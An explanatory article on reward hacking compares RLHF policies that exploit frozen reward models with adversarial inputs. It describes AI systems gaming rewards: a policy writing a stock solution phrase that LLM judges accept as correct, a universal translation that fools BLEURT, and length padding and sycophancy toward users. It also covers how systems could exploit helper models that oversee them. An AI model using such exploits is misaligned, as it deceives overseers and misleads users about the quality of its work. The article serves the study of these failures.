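# Exploits that trained policies find in frozen reward models, compared with adversarial inputs

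## Reward models, policy training and adversarial inputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using human judgments of what the models write. People compare responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. These scores are much cheaper than human comparisons, so a language model can train on far more scores than people could supply. But the reward model copies human judgment imperfectly. Long training against a frozen reward model, one whose weights no longer change, tends to produce responses that score well without being good, such as padded or flattering answers, endless repetition, and sometimes text that is no longer language.

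Another branch of machine learning studies adversarial inputs, which are found by optimization and make a network err where a person would not. Training a language model against a frozen reward model is also optimization, and it also ends up producing text that a fixed network misjudges. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the language model an adversarial attacker, or whether its exploits are milder and mostly exaggerate features that people already like. The answer depends on details of both procedures.

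### How a reward model is fitted

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimizing the language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a typical case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. Hired labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

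The reward model itself is usually a language model with a new last layer, which turns the network's final internal state into a score $R(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, links scores to choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard form, in which the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

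$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to minimize, on average over the pairs,

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

This loss is 0.69 when the two responses tie, about 0.05 when the preferred response leads by three points, and just over 3 when the rejected response leads by three. The pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order therefore influence training most.

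Since the loss depends only on the differences between scores, adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and a score of 6 means little unless one knows what ordinary responses get. More importantly, the loss includes only responses that somebody compared, so it doesn't constrain the score of a text unlike any of them, and the network has to extrapolate. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) traces systematic failures to this gap between a limited set of annotated examples and the range of things a model can write. InstructGPT's reward models did generalize fairly well to new people, predicting the choices of labelers outside their training data 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labelers inside it, but this is little evidence of how well they score unfamiliar text.

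For mathematics and other stepwise work, a variant called the process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. It is trained on steps labeled as correct or incorrect.

### How a policy trains on the scores

The language model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. It starts as a copy of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that already follows instructions. Training then repeats a short loop. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update to the weights makes the high scorers more likely. *Back to Basics* (2024) treats the whole response as a single action, which gives the update a simple form:

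$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more probable, and $b$ is a baseline such as the average of past rewards. Suppose the policy writes four answers that score 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a baseline of 3. The update raises the probability of the top answer with a weight of 3 and lowers the probability of the two weakest with weights of 2 and 1. The remaining answer gets a weight of 0. Over many rounds, the policy learns to produce whatever the top answers have in common. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization, a refinement that follows the same principle but limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy.

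The score is a constant in this formula. The procedure differentiates the policy's probabilities but not the reward model, so it would work just as well if a person typed in the scores.

Most RLHF adds a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The KL-penalized objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

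where $D$ is the collection of prompts and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, measured in nats. It is zero while the policy still matches the reference. If the policy always gives one answer that the reference would give once in 22,000 tries, the divergence on that prompt is 10 nats, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it costs one point of reward.

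OpenAI added the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which further training raises the proxy reward (the score being optimized) but lowers the gold reward (a better judge's assessment, used only as a check). The objective's exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$, shows how strongly the penalty restrains the policy. A text that is 100 nats less likely than an ordinary answer under the reference policy must score $100\beta$ points higher to become equally likely, or ten points higher with $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty therefore discourages strange text, but a high enough reward can still outweigh it. The penalty has also become less common. Lambert notes that many adaptations of RLHF code for training reasoning models switch it off.

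Developers can replace the reward model as the policy changes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes repeating the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses and fitting a new reward model to them. Between replacements, the policy still trains against a frozen reward model.

### Adversarial inputs, from pictures to text

The term "adversarial examples" comes from work on image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network labeled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. The changes they found were nearly invisible. Random noise was much less effective. The network still correctly labeled about half of the handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it mislabeled every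 digit with a far smaller, optimized change. The paper suggests that the errors lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

The altered digits also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. The share that did so ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks, and was sizeable even when the second network had trained on entirely separate data.

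*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the nearly linear behavior of networks and the large number of pixels in a picture. If each of $n$ inputs moves by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the weighted sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$, even though no single change is noticeable. The gradient of the network's error with respect to the input gives the direction for every pixel, so one gradient computation is enough for an attack.

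Text does not allow tiny nudges, since a letter either changes or stays. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way round this. Their method represents each position in a text as a row of switches, one per character of the alphabet, with a single switch on. The gradient of the classifier's loss $J$ estimates what turning each switch up or down would do, so the estimated effect of replacing character $a$ with character $b$ at position $i$ is

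$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. The attacker makes the most promising swap and repeats. In one example, the classifier labeled a news sentence containing the phrase "mood of optimism" as world news with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P made the classifier label the sentence as science and technology with 95% confidence. Such edits had little effect on people, whose median accuracy at the same task fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

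The same swap works on tokens, the words and word pieces that language models read, and on reward models if the attacker replaces the classifier's loss with the score $R(x,y)$. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) start from a response that human raters rejected. At each step, they score 256 edited versions and keep the best 16, for up to 512 steps. The attack counts as a success if the edited response outscores the one that raters chose. They also run the search without gradients, taking candidate edits from simple typing errors or from a language model that fills in blanks. Both versions are input search because the attacker changes only the text and leaves the reward model and every other network unchanged.

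Swapping a word can change the meaning of a text, a problem that small pixel changes to an image do not raise. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, a classifier is right to change its label. When Ebrahimi and colleagues restricted swaps to close synonyms, one or two swaps made a sentiment classifier mislabel only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly. Similarly, a reward model should give a response a higher score when an edit corrects a mistake, so somebody has to read the text to tell whether a rise in score after a search is an error.

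The classic definition also requires a small change to a natural input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes pairs of pictures that look identical to the eye. A policy writes its response from scratch, so it has no original to stay close to. Only the disagreement between network and person carries over from the definition.

### The two searches side by side

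Input search takes one prompt $x$ and looks for one text:

$$\max_{y} \; R(x, y)$$

Policy training, leaving the KL penalty aside, looks for one set of weights:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big]$$

With unlimited capacity and a perfect optimizer, training a policy would have the same solution as searching for the highest-scoring text for each prompt, because a policy that always produced that text would also have the highest possible average score. Real training stops far short of that solution. An input search can tailor its text to a single prompt, but a policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that raises the score on one prompt also changes the responses to others. Training therefore reinforces habits that raise the score across many prompts far more often than exploits that work on only one.

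The two methods also get different information from the reward model. A gradient-guided search gets an estimate of how the score would change for every replacement at every position, including replacements no writer would think of. The policy gets only one score for each response it samples. If a high-scoring string has a probability of $e^{-100}$ under the current policy, the policy will in practice never sample it. Its high score then has no effect on training unless less extreme versions also score well and learning them makes the string more likely.

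Some attacks fall between these two. Bukharin and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a policy to fool a reward model, rewarding responses that the target scores highly and a second reward model scores low. The training method is the same as in ordinary RLHF, but the objective is different. An attack can therefore be adversarial even if it trains weights instead of editing text.

### Four tests for an exploit

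Whether a given exploit belongs with adversarial inputs depends on several things that can vary separately.

The reader test classifies exploits by whether a person reading the response sees that it is bad. Semantic exploits are readable and raise the score through a recognizable trait such as length, agreement or a confident tone, while people immediately recognize non-linguistic exploits as gibberish.

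The gold-reward test checks whether a better judge gives the response a low score. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reward model ranks one response above another and the gold reward ranks them the other way. Similar responses can meet that condition by chance, so their synthetic experiments also require the response to score above the starting model's average on the reward model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below its average on the gold reward. The gold judge in those experiments is a larger reward model, which can also misjudge some responses. In other experiments, the judges are people or strong language models.

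The rater test shows people the responses and counts their choices to determine whether the excess score comes from a preference that human raters really have or from an error of the network alone. Casper and colleagues point out that a reward model learns human approval, which is not the same as what is good, and that language models can earn approval by sounding confident when they are wrong. In such a case the network reproduces its raters' preferences accurately, and the error is in the ratings.

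A universal exploit is a single output or trait that raises a reward model's score on nearly every prompt. A separate test for transfer checks whether the exploit also raises other reward models' scores, especially those of models trained on different data.

In an invented example, a user asks how long to boil an egg. The reward model gives a short correct answer a score of 3.0. It gives 4.1 to a padded answer with the same times plus an introduction, some history of the egg and a closing summary. It gives 6.0 to a string of unrelated word fragments and punctuation.

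Readers may find the padded answer tiresome, but few would call it broken, and nobody would accept the gibberish. A careful judge might rank the padded answer slightly below the short one, which would meet the loose condition for a successful attack but almost certainly not the strict one. The gibberish meets both. The rater test can give a mixed result. A lead of 1.1 points predicts that 75% of raters will prefer the padded answer to the short one. If 60% do, their preference for length accounts for about 0.4 of the lead, and the other 0.7 is the network's overestimate of that preference. The gibberish's whole lead is error, because raters have no preference for gibberish.

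Padding such as an introduction and a summary does not have to be tailored to the question, and other reward models will probably reward it too if their raters also liked long answers. The gibberish may or may not work on other prompts and other reward models, and it would have to be tested on them to find out. Even if it did work, that would not show that people like it, because the altered digits of Szegedy and colleagues also fooled other networks, none of which were trained on human preferences.

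## The view that a policy trained on a frozen reward model is an adversarial attacker

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives an early statement of this view. It lists reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend, as an open research problem. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. The paper describes such a system as having "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", because the system gains from any mistake in the reward. The system also has an advantage because it keeps changing, while the reward function is usually static and cannot respond.

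A learned reward that uses a neural network to judge something abstract may be vulnerable to adversarial inputs, as image classifiers are. It could be hacked if it is far too high along even one dimension of its input. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats adversarial inputs as only one cause of reward hacking. Another is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimizes it. For example, a robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses may pour bleach down the drain, even if no network in the system is flawed.

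*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also links reward hacking to the adversarial inputs described by Szegedy and colleagues, but with the reservation that an agent has to bring about the right observations in its environment, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can feed it any picture. A robot may have no way to make its camera record a particular pattern of pixels. A language model faces almost no such obstacle, because it can write any sequence of tokens and its text goes straight into the reward model.

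### Why the update favors errors

Splitting the score into two parts, $R(x,y) = G(x,y) + E(x,y)$, where $G$ is the gold reward and $E$ is the reward model's error, shows most clearly what a policy has in common with an attacker. The policy update depends only on the sum, so a response that gains two points of quality gets the same reinforcement as one that loses three points of quality and gains five points of error. This can happen without any intention to deceive, even if the policy has no knowledge that a reward model exists.

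The split also shows where the analogy is weakest. The attack of Bukharin and colleagues searches directly for error, while ordinary training maximizes $G + E$, and nothing steers it toward error as long as real improvements are easier to find. The attacker view therefore also depends on the claim that easy improvements run out while a network's errors on unfamiliar text can keep adding to the score.

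Freezing the reward model makes exploitation more likely. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that training moves the policy's responses away from the ones used to fit the reward model, and the fixed model's errors grow. The paper's remedy lets part of the reward model keep learning during training and gives it access to the policy's internal states. This raised the policy's win rate on a dialogue benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0%. The result fits the idea that a frozen reward model is easier to exploit, but the gain may not come from unfreezing alone, because the internal states also give the reward model new information.

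### Incentive and ability

Alignment researchers have since extended the point to pairs of AI systems in general. Many proposals for making a powerful system safe rely on a second system, a helper, that trains or checks the main one. If the helper has exploitable flaws, the proposal works only as long as the main system doesn't find them. Whether it does depends on its incentive, meaning how much it gains from a flaw, and on its ability. Its ability depends on the computing power available for the search and on what it can learn about the helper, which may be the helper's full weights, its answers to queries or just its general design.

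These researchers rate several proposals by incentive and ability, and they call the ratings subjective. They rate reinforcement learning on a learned reward model as high risk overall. The policy's ability is medium, but its incentive is high because training partly rewards it for exploiting the reward model. Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult to judge unaided, gets the same ratings for the same reason.

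Imitation learning is also rated medium for ability, but low for incentive and low to medium for overall risk. It trains a model to match human demonstrations, so the model gains nothing by producing strange text that some network overrates. Incentive accounts for the whole difference between the ratings for RLHF and imitation learning. Auditing tools, which inspect a model without training it, are also rated low to medium for risk. Developers still put some pressure on a model if they adjust it until it passes an audit.

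The least obvious rating is the medium overall risk for iterated distillation and amplification. In this scheme, copies of an imitation-trained model answer parts of a hard question for one another, and a new model learns from the combined answer. The model has a high ability to exploit its helper, because the helper is a near copy of it, but a low incentive to do so.

The argument also assumes that helpers have flaws. Its supporters point out that image classifiers remained vulnerable after almost a decade of work on defenses, and that even strong performance offers little protection. The Go program KataGo is trained to withstand opponents, yet researchers trained an adversarial policy that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Like an RLHF policy, the adversarial policy learned by updating its weights. But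 it was rewarded only for winning, which against a much stronger player meant finding mistakes, whereas an RLHF policy can also raise its score by writing better answers.

An attacker can succeed with access only to a reward model's scores. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained an attacker by reinforcement learning on a leading reward model's scores, with no gradients from the reward model and no KL penalty. In their two setups, 97.6% and 100% of the attacker's gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random tokens averaged −3.4 points against GPT-5's 17.5, so the reward model did not give high scores to all unfamiliar text. Training had found particular patterns that it overrated. But a fixed mapping replaced the attacker's tokens with other tokens before the reward model scored them, which helped the attacker move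 away from ordinary language. The result shows that the standard update can find severe errors once something puts them within reach, but it does not show that ordinary RLHF will reach them.

A frozen reward model isn't corrected by regular human feedback, which critics say would fix such errors before they did much damage.

### Summaries that turned into a template

If the attacker view is right, some ordinary training runs should end with the policy writing text that scores well on almost any prompt, even though nobody intended an attack. Several runs have come close to this. These are failures that researchers noticed and reported, so they show what can happen but not how often.

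In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. To see how far they could optimize against a reward model, they trained policies against an early version of theirs, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared the results with human-written reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

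The paper includes summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. On average, the starting model had less than a 1 in $10^{108}$ chance of writing a given one of these summaries. So training must have reached them through a series of intermediate habits, each of which raised the score.

The summaries follow a template in which somebody is "stubbornly" doing or postponing something, often despite a reasonable offer of compromise. Next come three question marks, a claim that this is harming the person's progress or relationships, the same misspelling of "thought", and usually a demand for change with swearing and a plea for help. The summary of one post, by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, says that he keeps postponing the hobby and that this is harming him academically.

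The paper describes these samples as long, low-quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but adds that they "do still reflect the rough gist of the post". Supporters of the attacker view have therefore overstated the case by citing them as gibberish. Nearly all the samples share a template, but their subject still depends on the prompt, so a reader can tell the gymnastics summary from the one about a broken fridge.

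On the reader test, the text is legible but obviously bad. The labelers' comparisons serve as both the gold-reward test and the rater test, and they contradict the reward model on both. Human taste may explain some of the extra length, though even the project's later 6.7-billion-parameter reward model undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter, choosing them 62.6% of the time where people chose them 76.4% of the time. A repeated misspelling is much harder to explain as something labelers wanted.

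The falling curve does not by itself show that the policy has found adversarial inputs. In the same paper, optimizing ROUGE, a formula that measures word overlap with a reference summary, also made summaries worse after a certain point, and the decline began sooner than with the reward models. ROUGE has no learned weights, so it lacks the hidden errors of a neural network. Goodhart's law predicts a growing gap between proxy and gold reward for any imperfect measure, so evidence for an adversarial input has to come from the text that training finds.

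### Translations that ignored the source

A machine translation run separated the output from the prompt much more completely. BLEURT is a neural network trained on human judgments to score a translation against a reference translation. It works much like a reward model, except that it sees a correct answer. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used BLEURT and five other metrics, one at a time, to further train translation models that already worked well.

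Their method, minimum risk training, generates 12 candidate translations $\hat{y}$ of each source sentence $x$ and minimizes the expected loss

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{\hat{y}} P(\hat{y} \mid x; \theta)\, \Delta(\hat{y}, y)$$

where $y$ is the reference and the loss $\Delta$ is low when the metric's score is high. Apart from the reversed sign, this is policy training without a KL penalty. The metric stays fixed, and the procedure uses its scores without differentiating it.

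Training the model to translate English into German raised its BLEURT score by 15%. Over the same period BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, fell by 100%, and COMET, another network trained on human judgments, went from positive to negative. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, the model gave one output 689 times and a nearly identical one 386 times, which together made up 36% of its translations. Both are German texts that praise a hotel's location and staff and contain a word that doesn't exist. BLEURT scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, and one such text scored 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was the letter "a".

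The entropy of the outputs, a measure of their variety, shows the collapse. The human translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the value for 3,003 different sentences. The model's outputs had 6.58 bits, about as much variety as 96 equally common sentences. The model reached its best BLEURT score after 5,750 updates of this training, compared with 163,000 updates of ordinary translation training beforehand.

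Anyone who saw the source sentence would reject the hotel review, but someone who saw only the output might take it for slightly clumsy German. If the other metrics are treated as the gold reward, the output is also clearly worse, since all of them fell. Yan and colleagues relied on those metrics and on reading the outputs, not on human ratings, but no plausible rater would prefer a hotel review to a translation of an unrelated sentence. The exploit is also universal, because one text scores well against almost any reference. It does not transfer, however, since it scored low on the other metrics, and training on the average of BLEURT and either BERTScore or COMET brought the variety of the outputs back to that of the human translations.

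Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation model's training data. They suggest that this made such sentences easy for the model to produce, and that BLEURT was lenient toward them because its training data draws on the same kind of text. The policy thus seems to have found an error close to text it already produced easily, whereas an attacker free to choose any text would have had no particular reason to write about a hotel.

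A second metric, BARTScore, failed more crudely. It scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. It isn't trained on human ratings, so there was no rater preference to exaggerate. A German-to-English translation model trained to maximize BARTScore often just repeated the name of a holiday island.

The other four metrics did not collapse. Training on COMET, for instance, lowered the BLEU score for English to German by 15% but improved most of the neural metrics. Even BLEURT gave good results when the model translated into English. These results don't fit well with the claim that an optimizer will break any frozen network it trains on, at least in runs of this length. But Yan and colleagues point out that they found flaws by looking for disagreement between metrics, so they would have missed a flaw that all the metrics shared.

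### Answers that contain no answer

In the experiment behind *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a policy answered questions, and a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference answer. Having the correct answer should make a judge especially hard to fool. The policy got a reward of 1 if the judge said the answers matched and 0 if not. The judge was a prompted general-purpose model, not a network fitted to human preferences, but it served as a frozen reward model.

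One run collapsed, with the policy's responses shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence rose sharply. The policy had learned to write only a stock phrase announcing a solution, and the judge kept accepting these responses as correct.

Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such texts on a range of judges, using five sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. Some were opening phrases like those from the collapsed run, in several languages. The researchers added the others themselves, using single punctuation marks or a blank space. None of the ten contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

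| Judge | Type | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one text on one dataset |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LLaMA3-70B | General-purpose | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | General-purpose | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (judge in the collapsed run) | General-purpose | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | Answer checker | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General-purpose | 12.6% | 31.0% |
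| Claude 4 Sonnet | General-purpose | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | Answer checker | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | General-purpose | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | Answer checker | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-32B | Retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM-7B | Retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current judges. On 500 ordinary answers, one of the same judges, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a kappa of 0.88 with human graders, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge can therefore agree closely with people on normal text and still accept an empty response two times out of three. Image classifiers also combine high accuracy with easily triggered errors.

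The stock phrases plainly answer nothing, and the reference answers, the gold standard, confirm this. The judge could not have been copying a human preference for blank answers, because there is none. The phrases are nearly universal for the weakest judges. They also transfer, since phrases like those the policy learned against Qwen2.5-72B worked on models from other companies. Of these runs, this one most closely matches the adversarial inputs of Szegedy and colleagues, some of which also transferred.

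When Qwen2.5-72B judged responses using only the reference answer, without the question, its average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on a set of school arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. The arithmetic result would fit a judge that solves the problem itself and then compares its own answer, instead of the response, with the reference. If so, the flaw lies in how the judge does the task, and the stock phrase merely allows the mistake.

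The flaw was also easy to repair. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 generated solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these sentences as wrong and added them to 160,000 existing training examples. Judges trained on the combined data rejected nearly all of the ten texts, none of which appeared in the added data, and still agreed closely with human graders. Few defenses for image classifiers have worked so well with so little effort. However, a fixed list of ten texts is an easier test than a new policy trained against the repaired judge, because the policy could find errors that remain.

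### Readable exploits can be adversarial

Almost all text from these runs is readable. The Reddit summaries are crude English, the universal translation is a hotel review, and the judges accepted stock phrases as well as punctuation. Only Zhang and colleagues' attack produced real gibberish, and it needed a token mapping. Zhang and colleagues group the stock phrases with padding and flattery as readable manipulations, and argue that a longer, more flattering answer can seem better even to a careful reader. One could conclude that ordinary training only exaggerates normal language, and that "adversarial" should be kept for gibberish.

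Adversarial inputs can be readable. People could still read the digits that Szegedy and colleagues altered and the news sentences that Ebrahimi and colleagues edited. In both cases the input counts as adversarial because a person reads it correctly and the network doesn't. Gibberish is a special case, in which the correct reading is that the text means nothing. Even the deliberate attacker in Bukharin and colleagues' work writes readable responses.

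The rater test divides the cases better than readability does. Human raters often like padding and flattery, which explains at least part of the high score. The hotel review and the empty answer are just as readable, but rater preferences could not explain their scores. By that standard, ordinary training found adversarial inputs in both of those runs. The Reddit summaries are a mixed case, because people may also favor length to some extent, but the labelers rejected the misspelled template.

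## The view that the exploits are milder and follow what human raters like

If human raters reward length, agreement and a confident tone, a reward model that gives a long, agreeable answer a high score may be predicting their ratings correctly. Policies commonly exaggerate these traits. On the milder view, policies that do so are exploiting the raters' preferences, which has little in common with altering images of digits to fool a classifier.

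Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, help to state this claim precisely by separating the rating that a person gives from both true quality and the score used in training. With that rating written as $H$, the reward model's error splits into two parts:

$$R - G = (H - G) + (R - H)$$

$H - G$ is the raters' error, and $R - H$ is the reward model's error in predicting the raters. Gibberish scores highly only because of the reward model's error. Supporters of the milder view expect ordinary training to exploit mostly the raters' error.

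### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal et al. (2023) measured how much of a policy's gain in reward comes just from writing longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains preferences between technical answers, inferred from upvotes. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model was instructed to write both the better and the worse response.

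The researchers sorted responses from before and after training by length into 20-token bins and compared average scores within each bin. If the policy had learned to write better answers at any given length, scores within the bins would have risen about as much as the overall average. On WebGPT, the overall average rose by 0.82 points, while the average within bins rose by 0.02.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
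|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| How often the longer response wins in the preference data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
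| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The 2% for WebGPT is based on few comparisons, because the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. A KL penalty three times as strong kept the lengths closer together, and the share of the gain not due to length was then 15%, so length was still the main source.

Singhal and colleagues next threw the reward model away and rewarded length alone, using

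$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target length between 120 and 250 tokens. Policies trained on this formula did about as well against the starting model as policies trained on the learned reward. The judges were prompted OpenAI models, which may themselves favor long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, and these won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Training on length without a KL penalty also did worse on those two sets. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty makes repetition expensive, so the policy has to reach the target by adding detail. This fits the milder view very well, since even a reward that knows nothing about quality led the policy to write answers that the judges liked.

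The last two rows of the table fit this view less well. WebGPT is the only one of the three sets with preferences from hired raters, who chose the longer answer just 55.7% of the time. That corresponds to a lead of 0.23 points in the Bradley-Terry formula. Yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Its 0.82-point gain predicts that people would prefer the trained policy's answers 69% of the time, but the simulated judges preferred them 58% of the time. The comparison is rough, because training more than doubled the length of the answers and raters may like a difference of that size more than a typical one, but it suggests that the reward model exaggerated a weak preference.

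The way the reward models learned supports this view. Their predictions stayed close to a tie on most training pairs. In most of the pairs they learned with confidence, the longer response won, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually favored the longer response. Length is easy to detect, so the models relied on it more than the raters did.

Balancing the data so that long and short responses won equally often had mixed results. On Stack, it removed the correlation with length, and judges preferred the resulting policy's shorter answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model then predicted raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, barely above chance. Length padding thus involves both terms of the error, because raters prefer longer answers and the reward model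 exaggerates that preference.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

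To see whether human preferences encourage such behavior, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its own assistants. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted people's choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big), \qquad \phi_i \in \{-1, 0, +1\}$$

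Here $\phi_i$ indicates which response has more of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that people seem to give that feature. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though no feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6%. People also tended to prefer more truthful responses.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. So a short list of traits that anyone can recognize predicts ordinary choices about as well as a large network does. This is good evidence that reward models mostly track these traits when they compare normal responses. It provides little evidence about how they score unfamiliar text, where two models that agree on ordinary pairs can still differ widely.

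If raters reward agreement, stronger optimization should produce more of it. Sharma and colleagues tested this on Claude 2's reward model, which was trained on both human and AI judgments. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses (here up to 32) and keeps the one with the highest score, reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing an answer to suit the user and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 came to repeat users' mistakes and tailor feedback to their stated opinions more often. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

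A further experiment compared the reward model's preferences with people's. The researchers wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions and, for each, picked a convincing response that agreed with the user from 4,096 samples. The reward model preferred these responses to a bare correction 95% of the time, although this may partly have been because they gave a fuller explanation. When the correction also explained the facts, the reward model usually preferred it, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the false answer 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also generally preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. On this task, the reward model's preferences resemble those of its raters, as the milder view predicts.

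The crowd-workers had no internet access, so a good argument could mislead them, but they did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the responses were not flattering them. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research in this field for not evaluating how people perceive sycophantic responses. Such evaluation matters here because an exploit that follows raters' preferences has to appeal to the raters.

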